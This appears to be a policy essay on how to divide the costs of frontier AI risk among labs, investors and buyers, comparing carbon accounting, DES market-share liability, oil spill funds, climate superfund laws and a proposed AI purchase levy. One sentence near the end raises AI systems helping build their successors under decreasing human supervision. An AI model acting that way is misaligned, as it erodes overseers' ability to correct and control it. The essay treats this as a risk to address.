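Even unspent capital matters, because it lets a lab sign contracts that it could not pay for from current sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Share sales in November raised another $117.6 billion before fees. The $264 billion total is about 30% of the $895.4 billion the company has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

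The other $631 billion has to come from future customers or future investors, and the investors will presumably want customers to repay them. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off. Much of the spending is hard to undo if the customers don't appear. Tully finds that seven large computing deals total $630 billion, and that 70% of that value cannot be cancelled.

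The capital that investors provide today is partly an advance on what they expect buyers to pay later. Suppose investors put up $10 billion for a computing cluster in 2026, a lab uses it to train a dangerous model in 2027, and buyers repay the money by 2030. An accounting based only on cash would attribute the danger entirely to the investors in 2027 and entirely to the buyers by 2030.

Assigning the risk to later customers is hard to defend, since someone who first buys a subscription in 2029 could not have influenced a decision made in 2026. If the model causes a catastrophe in 2028, those customers will never exist, and a formula that depends on their payments will leave part of the risk unassigned. It seems more reasonable to assign the risk to the lab and its investors when they take it.

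Buyers also bear some responsibility for the investment. Investors put up the $10 billion because they expected people to buy whatever came out, so a bank that waits for others to build the model and then pays for it is doing what they counted on. The bank's current spending of $10 million covers very little of the $895 billion, but a satisfied customer's growing bill is also evidence that there will be more such customers. How strong that evidence is depends on what investors already expected, which the invoice doesn't show.

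### Passing each unit on once

Lenzen and colleagues describe a dilemma for the committee writing standards for the ecological footprint, a measure of the land needed to support an activity. The committee wanted both companies and consumers to have footprints, each footprint to cover the product's full life cycle, and all the footprints to add up to the national total. Only two of these goals can be fully met at once. Scope 3 footprints don't add up to the national total, and the value-added rule leaves part of the life cycle out of each company's footprint.

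In *Accounting for Climate Change* (2021), the accounting scholars Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed another way to keep the total correct. Their *E-liability* method treats emissions like the cost of inventory. A company records the emissions it releases, adds those that came with its purchases, and assigns the sum to its products. When it sells a product, it moves that product's emissions from its own books to the buyer's. If a pulp producer emits 5 tonnes and the paper mill emits 10 more, the mill passes all 15 tonnes to the bank along with the paper.

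Each tonne of emissions is on one company's books at a time, and an auditor can trace it from one company to the next. The buyer can also see the emissions from the particular paper it bought, so a cleaner mill can show customers that its paper is cleaner. The bank is assigned the same 15 tonnes whether it paid full price or negotiated a discount, whereas a share based on spending would change with the price.

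An AI lab could record the risk of developing a model and pass it on gradually as it sold the model's output, much as a manufacturer spreads the cost of a machine over the goods it makes. This works quite well for the $10 billion cluster, because the risk would stay on the lab's books in 2027, when only the investors had paid, and would move to customers as they bought. If nobody wanted the model, or if the lab used it only for its own research, the risk would stay with the lab.

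However, each sale would also reduce the risk recorded for the lab. A mill that has sold its paper can't undo the emissions from making it, but a lab that has sold access to a model can still withdraw it, strengthen its safeguards or stop training the next one. The lab's books might therefore show almost no risk when it had the most power to reduce it. Kaplan and Ramanna's method also starts from measured emissions, and no lab can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to assign a share of it to each sale.

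### Why charging twice can be efficient

The E-liability method treats double counting as an error, but in *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting*, Caro, Corbett, Tan and Zuidwijk find that it can be useful. They model supply chains in which several firms can affect the same emissions, and ask how much of the total each firm should answer for to get the best effort from all of them. In one scenario, an authority taxes the firms on their allocated emissions. In the other, a leading firm offsets the whole chain's emissions and recovers some of the cost from the others. In both, getting the best effort requires allocations that add up to more than the actual emissions, even if the price of carbon equals the harm caused by the emissions.

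For example, suppose a tonne of carbon does $100 of harm. The mill could cut one tonne by repairing its boiler, and the bank could cut another by accepting thinner paper. Each step costs $70, so both are worth taking. If the two firms split the charge for each tonne equally, each step saves the firm that takes it only $50, so neither acts. If both firms pay the full charge for every tonne, each step saves the firm that takes it $100, so both act. Together they spend $140 and prevent $200 of harm.

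The Shapley scheme for supply chains does not escape this problem, because counting each tonne only once is what weakens each firm's incentive.

Charging customers for harm in proportion to their spending gives each one almost no incentive to press a lab for safety. Suppose a bank with a 0.028% spending share could persuade Anthropic to accept outside testing that would prevent $5 million of expected harm, at a cost to the bank of $1 million in staff time and lost discounts. The testing would reduce the bank's charge by only about $1,400, so its managers would sensibly drop the idea. If the bank had to pay for all of the harm, the testing would save it $5 million, more than enough to cover the cost.

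If the authority charged every customer for all of a lab's risk, a person with a $20 subscription would owe as much as the bank, which would be unworkable. The authority could subtract a fixed credit from each bill and still preserve a firm's incentive, which depends on how its charge changes. The bank might then pay nothing on average and still gain $5 million from the testing. But every other customer on the same terms would also gain $5 million. If those terms applied to all 250 of Anthropic's $10 million customers, the authority would lose $1.25 billion in charges over an improvement worth $5 million, and 249 of the customers would have done nothing to bring it about.

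The argument for charging twice applies only to firms that can affect the outcome. A charge at full cost might make sense for the lab, its largest investors and the few customers it depends on. It would serve no purpose for subscribers, because they can't make the lab test anything.

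## Using spending shares to divide costs

Flat owners often split the cost of a new lift by floor area, so the owner of the largest flat pays the most without being blamed for wearing out the old one. Spending shares could likewise be a fair way to divide costs among buyers without assigning blame. The argument for using them this way has four premises.

1. Somebody has to pay for making the AI race less dangerous, or for repairing the damage it does.
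2. Buyers of frontier AI should pay part of that cost.
3. A rule for splitting the buyers' part should be cheap to apply, hard to dodge and roughly fair.
4. Splitting it by spending does this at least as well as any other rule.

If all four are true, buyers should pay in proportion to what they spend. The total is a budget in dollars, which a legislature can choose without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It also doesn't matter whether another customer would have taken the bank's place.

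Anyone who takes the risk seriously will accept the first premise. The second is more doubtful. Safety protects everyone, and governments usually fund that kind of protection, such as an army, from general taxes. The best reason to charge buyers instead is that people who never use the models already bear the risk, and it seems unfair to make them pay for safety too. But that is an even better reason to charge the labs and their investors, who have more control and stand to gain more, so it supports charging buyers only as a supplement.

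A roughly fair split is good enough only when the sums are small. If the bank pays $160,000 on a $10 million contract when its fair share was $80,000, the $80,000 overpayment is annoying but tolerable. If a court charged the bank 0.028% of a trillion-dollar disaster, it would owe $280 million, and the same proportional error would be an overpayment of $140 million.

Courts and governments have used proportional rules to divide other costs, which helps in judging the fourth premise.

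### Market shares in the DES cases

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is the classic case of dividing damages by market share. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour and blamed it on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, all from the same formula. The harm took at least a decade to appear, and by then nobody could tell which company had made the pills her mother took. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant caused the injury, so the trial court had dismissed her case.

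Sindell's lawyers relied mainly on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired toward the same man and a shot hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the court made each hunter liable for all the damage unless that hunter could prove the shot wasn't his. But both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and the one that had made her mother's pills might not be among them.

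The judges therefore turned to market shares. Sindell claimed that six or seven companies had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, and if she sued them all, there was only a 10% chance that the company responsible would escape. The court held that a plaintiff must sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug, but it didn't set a figure. Each maker then pays a share of the judgment equal to its share of sales, unless it can prove that it didn't make the pills that caused the harm. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't start making DES until after Sindell was born.

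The court used market share because nobody knew who had supplied each woman's pills. A company's share was the probability that it had supplied any one woman, and over many women it approximated the company's share of the total harm. Suppose a company sold 20% of all DES, and 1,000 women each win $100,000. The company probably injured about 200 of them, causing $20 million of harm. Under the court's rule, it pays each of the 1,000 women $20,000, which also comes to $20 million.

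AI buyers only partly meet the first condition, that the products be interchangeable. A dollar buys a lab the same amount of computing whichever customer it comes from, just as DES was equally dangerous whichever company made it. But customers also differ in what they demand of a lab and what they do with its models, and neither depends on how much they spend.

They do not meet the second condition, that the maker is unknown. One company had made the pills that Sindell's mother took, and better records would have identified it. A lab knows exactly who its customers are, but it pools their money, so no record could show which customer's dollar made a model dangerous. The bank's 0.028% share is therefore not the probability that the bank's money made the model dangerous.

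The errors also would not even out. A DES maker that paid too much in one case paid too little in another, but a buyer would be billed only once for a one-time catastrophe. This strengthens Justice Richardson's objection, made in dissent, that a company could have to pay even when it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the plaintiff's injury. The objection has a good answer in the DES cases, because the company almost certainly injured somebody else, but a buyer of AI may have injured nobody.

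The court also had reasons for holding the companies liable that might not apply to buyers. Sindell alleged that the companies had sold DES without adequate tests or warnings, and the court reasoned that negligent companies should bear the cost before an innocent woman did. It added that manufacturers can insure themselves and are best placed to find defects. In the AI market, the manufacturers are the labs, so market-share liability would fit better if a criminal used an unidentified model to build a weapon and the victims sued every lab whose model could have helped. Even then, the models would differ in their safeguards, whereas every company's DES was the same drug.

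### When one party cannot pay

Under *several* liability, each party pays only its own share. Under *joint and several* liability, which the court imposed on the two hunters, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one party, which may then try to recover part of it from the others.

Suppose three customers with spending shares of 50%, 30% and 20% are liable for $100 million of damage, and the largest customer is bankrupt. Under several liability, the victims get $50 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $100 million from the other two, or from the smallest customer alone if it has the money.

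Joint and several liability protects victims better, but it makes little sense for a lab with 40 million small customers, because a court could hold a student with a $20 subscription liable for all the damage from a national disaster. If buyers are to be liable at all, their liability will have to be several, meaning that each owes only their own share, and victims will bear the shares of those who can't pay.

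Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that a defendant should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it, rather than facing the usual choice between full liability and none. The argument starts from the idea that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, exists to achieve corrective justice by making wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongly cause. On this view, if someone's wrongdoing was only part of what caused a loss, charging them for all of it goes too far and charging them nothing does not go far enough.

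Kaiserman's principle does not support *Sindell*'s proportional shares, though it may seem to. Each woman's injuries came from particular pills, so if the records had survived, under the principle, the companies that made those pills would have been responsible. A company's market share measured how likely it was to be a cause, not how much it contributed.

The principle gives even less support to charging buyers by spending. It applies only to wrongdoing, and buying legal software that millions of people use is not obviously wrong. A bank that did nothing wrong would owe nothing, however much it spent on the software. If buyers should pay anyway, the reason has to come from outside corrective justice, as it does for companies that import oil.

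### Oil receivers who pay by the tonne

When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner has to pay compensation even if neither the ship nor its crew was at fault, but can normally limit the amount to a figure based on the ship's tonnage. A second layer of compensation comes from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which are managed by governments and financed by companies that receive oil by sea (IOPC Funds, 2017). Some countries have also joined a third layer, the Supplementary Fund.

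The rule for the second layer is very close to a spending share. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil in a member country in a year has to contribute, whether it is a private company or a government body:

levy per tonne = total contributions needed ÷ total tonnes received in all member countries

The IOPC Funds' guide to contributions (2025) gives the latest figures. Members decided to raise £8 million for administration and smaller claims, and contributors had received about 1.445 billion tonnes of oil the year before. That comes to about 0.55 pence per tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes owes roughly £55,000.

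Large spills have their own accounts, which the refinery pays into whether or not it had any connection with the ship. After the *Marine Honour* spill in June 2024, members levied £45 million in two instalments, or about 3 pence for each tonne received in 2023. The refinery's share would be about £304,000. Because the charge is based on tonnage from the year before the spill, nobody can reduce it by importing less afterwards. Contributors get back any money left after the claims are settled. They recovered £38.3 million of the £78 million they paid for the *Nakhodka* spill of 1997.

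The oil spill funds are good evidence that buyers will pay by quantity without anyone finding them at fault. But three features of the oil trade make this easier. The shipowner pays first, so the party with the most control over the ship doesn't simply pass its bill to customers. Buyers' contributions are based on tonnes of oil, which don't fall when a buyer negotiates a discount. And oil counts each time it arrives by sea, so a cargo that makes two voyages counts twice, which seems sensible because each voyage could cause a spill. Spending on AI is much less closely tied to danger than oil shipments are.

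The oil funds can also wait until after a disaster to collect most of their money, because a spill that ruins a coastline still leaves the world's refineries operating and able to pay.

### Climate superfund laws

New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, charges producers for past emissions. It was meant to raise $75 billion over 25 years for projects such as flood protection and better drainage. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026), it covers companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas between 2000 and 2024, anywhere in the world. State officials would work out each company's share without having to find it at fault. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 76-0103*, the payments have to add up to the full amount, so a company with a tenth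 of the covered emissions would owe roughly $7.5 billion. The largest companies also cover the share of smaller emitters, which are exempt.

In New York State Senate's *S. 2129--B*, legislators chose a total of $75 billion and used emissions only to divide it. Careful defenders of a spending share would like to use AI buyers' invoices the same way. But the bill's findings also claim that by 2000 any reasonable company would have expected its emissions to be regulated. The legislators didn't need to prove fault, yet they still wanted to say that the companies had been warned. A charge on AI buyers would probably attract similar language, and buyers might reasonably resist a cost-sharing scheme that treated them as culprits.

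New York cannot currently enforce its Climate Superfund law. On August 31, 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the law would in effect regulate greenhouse gases, which the Clean Air Act leaves to the federal government, and that it intruded on foreign affairs. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* that state officials had only just begun working out who owed what. A second federal court blocked enforcement in September on similar grounds, and by late October the state was appealing both rulings.

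Vermont passed a law in 2024. A federal court heard two challenges to it in March 2026 but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. A pending US Supreme Court decision may supersede all of these cases. The Court heard arguments on October 5 about whether local governments can sue oil and gas companies over the costs of climate change, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026). Experts cited in Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* think the decision could make the New York ruling much less important.

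The New York judges objected to a state charging companies for worldwide emissions, for reasons that had little to do with proportional shares. A national levy on AI would avoid the conflict between state and federal power, but a state that charged buyers for their worldwide AI spending might well face it.

### Making frontier labs cover one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a proportional rule for AI that charges labs rather than buyers. Friedman starts from the fact that a company can't pay out more than it has. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no lab could pay for a disaster on that scale. Each lab therefore has little financial reason to guard against damage it couldn't pay for.

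Under the proposal, the lab that caused a catastrophe pays what it can, and the other frontier labs cover the rest in proportion to how risky each one is. Friedman would estimate riskiness with a formula based on computing, the size of the models and revenue from AI products, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits charges banks by a mix of risk measures. (A shorter version, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only computing and revenue.)

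Suppose a lab causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. Three other labs cover the remaining $300 billion in proportion to their risk scores. Their scores are 50, 30 and 20, so they pay $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion.

Dividing the costs of an accident is mainly meant to change what labs do beforehand. A lab that might have to pay for its rival's accident has a reason to watch the rival, share safety tools with it and agree on outside audits. The main worry is that a lab will take more risks if others pay part of the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only once the lab at fault has nothing left. But a bankrupt lab might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or might sell its technology to somebody worse, so Friedman also considers making the others pay before the lab runs out of money, combined with loans that the lab must repay.

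The proposal would give victims more money, but not nearly enough after the worst disasters. If four labs could each pay $150 billion, close to what Anthropic had available in September, they would cover less than 4% of a $16 trillion loss. Friedman accepts that the scheme would have little effect unless courts can hold the first lab liable. Computing and revenue also reflect a lab's size more than its care, so a lab that used a lot of computing to test its models could look riskier than one that skipped the tests.

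Buyers might end up paying even if the labs are billed, because labs could raise their prices in advance to prepare. A customer who spends twice as much would then bear twice as much of the increase.

### A levy on AI purchases

A levy could charge buyers directly, with a formula borrowed from the oil funds:

levy rate = yearly budget ÷ total spending on frontier AI

buyer's levy = levy rate × buyer's spending

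Anthropic and OpenAI have combined yearly revenue of about $62 billion, so raising $1 billion from their customers would require a 1.6% levy. The bank would pay about $161,000 a year, and a person with a $20 monthly subscription would pay $3.87 a year. (Dickens's median estimate of the harm, six cents per dollar spent, would imply a 6% levy.) If only customers who spend at least $100,000 had to pay, and they made up 74% of sales at both labs as they do at Anthropic, the rate would rise to about 2.2%. The bank would then pay $218,000, and 40 million people would pay no levy.

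The money should go mostly to prevention, including safety research, independent tests of new models, and emergency plans. Compensation shouldn't be the main purpose, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A smaller one could still bankrupt the labs and many of their customers just when victims needed the money. The levy therefore can't follow the oil funds in sending its largest invoices after an accident. It could set aside a reserve for accidents that society would survive, but this shouldn't be treated as full cover. American nuclear law has a similar gap. It caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available, even if the damage is greater, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

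The dispute over whether buyers should pay has limited practical importance, because a levy on buyers and a tax of the same size on the lab's sales would work out in much the same way. If a lab has a fixed amount of computing to sell and already charges as much as customers will pay, a 1.6% levy forces it to cut its price by about that much, so the lab bears the cost. If the lab keeps its prices low and has a waiting list, customers pay the levy on top and the queue gets a little shorter. A separate line on the invoice would at least let the bank's managers see what the charge was for.

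A levy on purchases would also charge nothing to free users or to a lab that kept its best model for its own research. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that labs may do this for long periods, with AI systems helping to build their successors under less and less human supervision. This internal use could be the most dangerous of all, and covering it would require a charge on the lab's computing as well.

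### Whether a flat rate rewards a safer choice

A levy set at a flat percentage of spending doesn't reward buyers for choosing a safer lab. A bank that spends $10 million owes $161,000 whichever lab it chooses. The levy can even slightly discourage the safer choice. If the more careful lab charges $11 million for the same work because its tests are expensive, the bank's levy rises to $177,000.

The oil funds have a version of this problem, since a refinery pays the same per tonne whether its oil came in a well-kept tanker or a rusty one. But shipowners have their own liability, and ship safety doesn't depend mainly on refineries, so a flat charge on refineries does little harm. A flat charge on AI buyers could also do little harm if labs were liable for their accidents and had to meet safety rules.

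A legislature that wanted the levy to steer buyers could vary the rate. Suppose two labs each earn $31 billion a year, and an independent body judges a dollar spent at one to be three times as dangerous as a dollar spent at the other. Raising the same $1 billion would require rates of 0.8% and 2.4%. The bank would save $161,000 a year, or 1.6% of its bill, by choosing the safer lab. Few companies would rebuild their software to save that much. At a budget of $10 billion, the gap would be 16% of the bill, which is enough to change some decisions. But an error in the safety ratings would then also move billions of dollars between labs.

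Rates based on test results would be easier to defend than rates based on a single judgment of each lab's character. For example, buyers might pay the lower rate for any model that outside experts tested before release. Labs would then have a reason to allow the tests, and the bank could check the rate before signing a contract.

### Whether payment becomes permission

People may feel free to do something once they have paid for it. In a field experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service.

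A levy on AI could have the same effect on the bank. Its managers might have planned to raise concerns about the lab's safety record at the next contract meeting. After seeing a $161,000 "AI safety levy" on the invoice, they could decide that someone else is dealing with the problem. The bank might even claim in its annual report that it has covered its share of AI risk. The levy makes things worse if the managers' questions would have done more good than the money.

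The comparison with day care isn't exact. The fine put a small price on lateness, which parents had felt guilty about, whereas most companies probably feel no guilt about buying AI, so they may have little restraint to lose. Parents could also avoid the fine by arriving on time, but the bank couldn't avoid the levy by behaving better. People don't usually think paying a fuel tax entitles them to drive dangerously.

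The law could reduce the danger by describing the payment as a contribution to public costs and forbidding companies from advertising it as an offset. It could also state that paying gives neither the buyer nor the lab any defence in court. Without this rule, labs might ask for a cap on their liability in return for collecting the levy, which would then come close to buying them permission.

Governments could come to depend on the money too. At a fixed rate, a safety agency's income would grow whenever AI sales grew, which is useful if the danger grows with them. But the agency would also lose income if it delayed a popular model. Governments could remove most of that conflict of interest by setting the budget first and then the rate, as the oil funds do, because the agency would receive the same $1 billion whether sales rose or fell.
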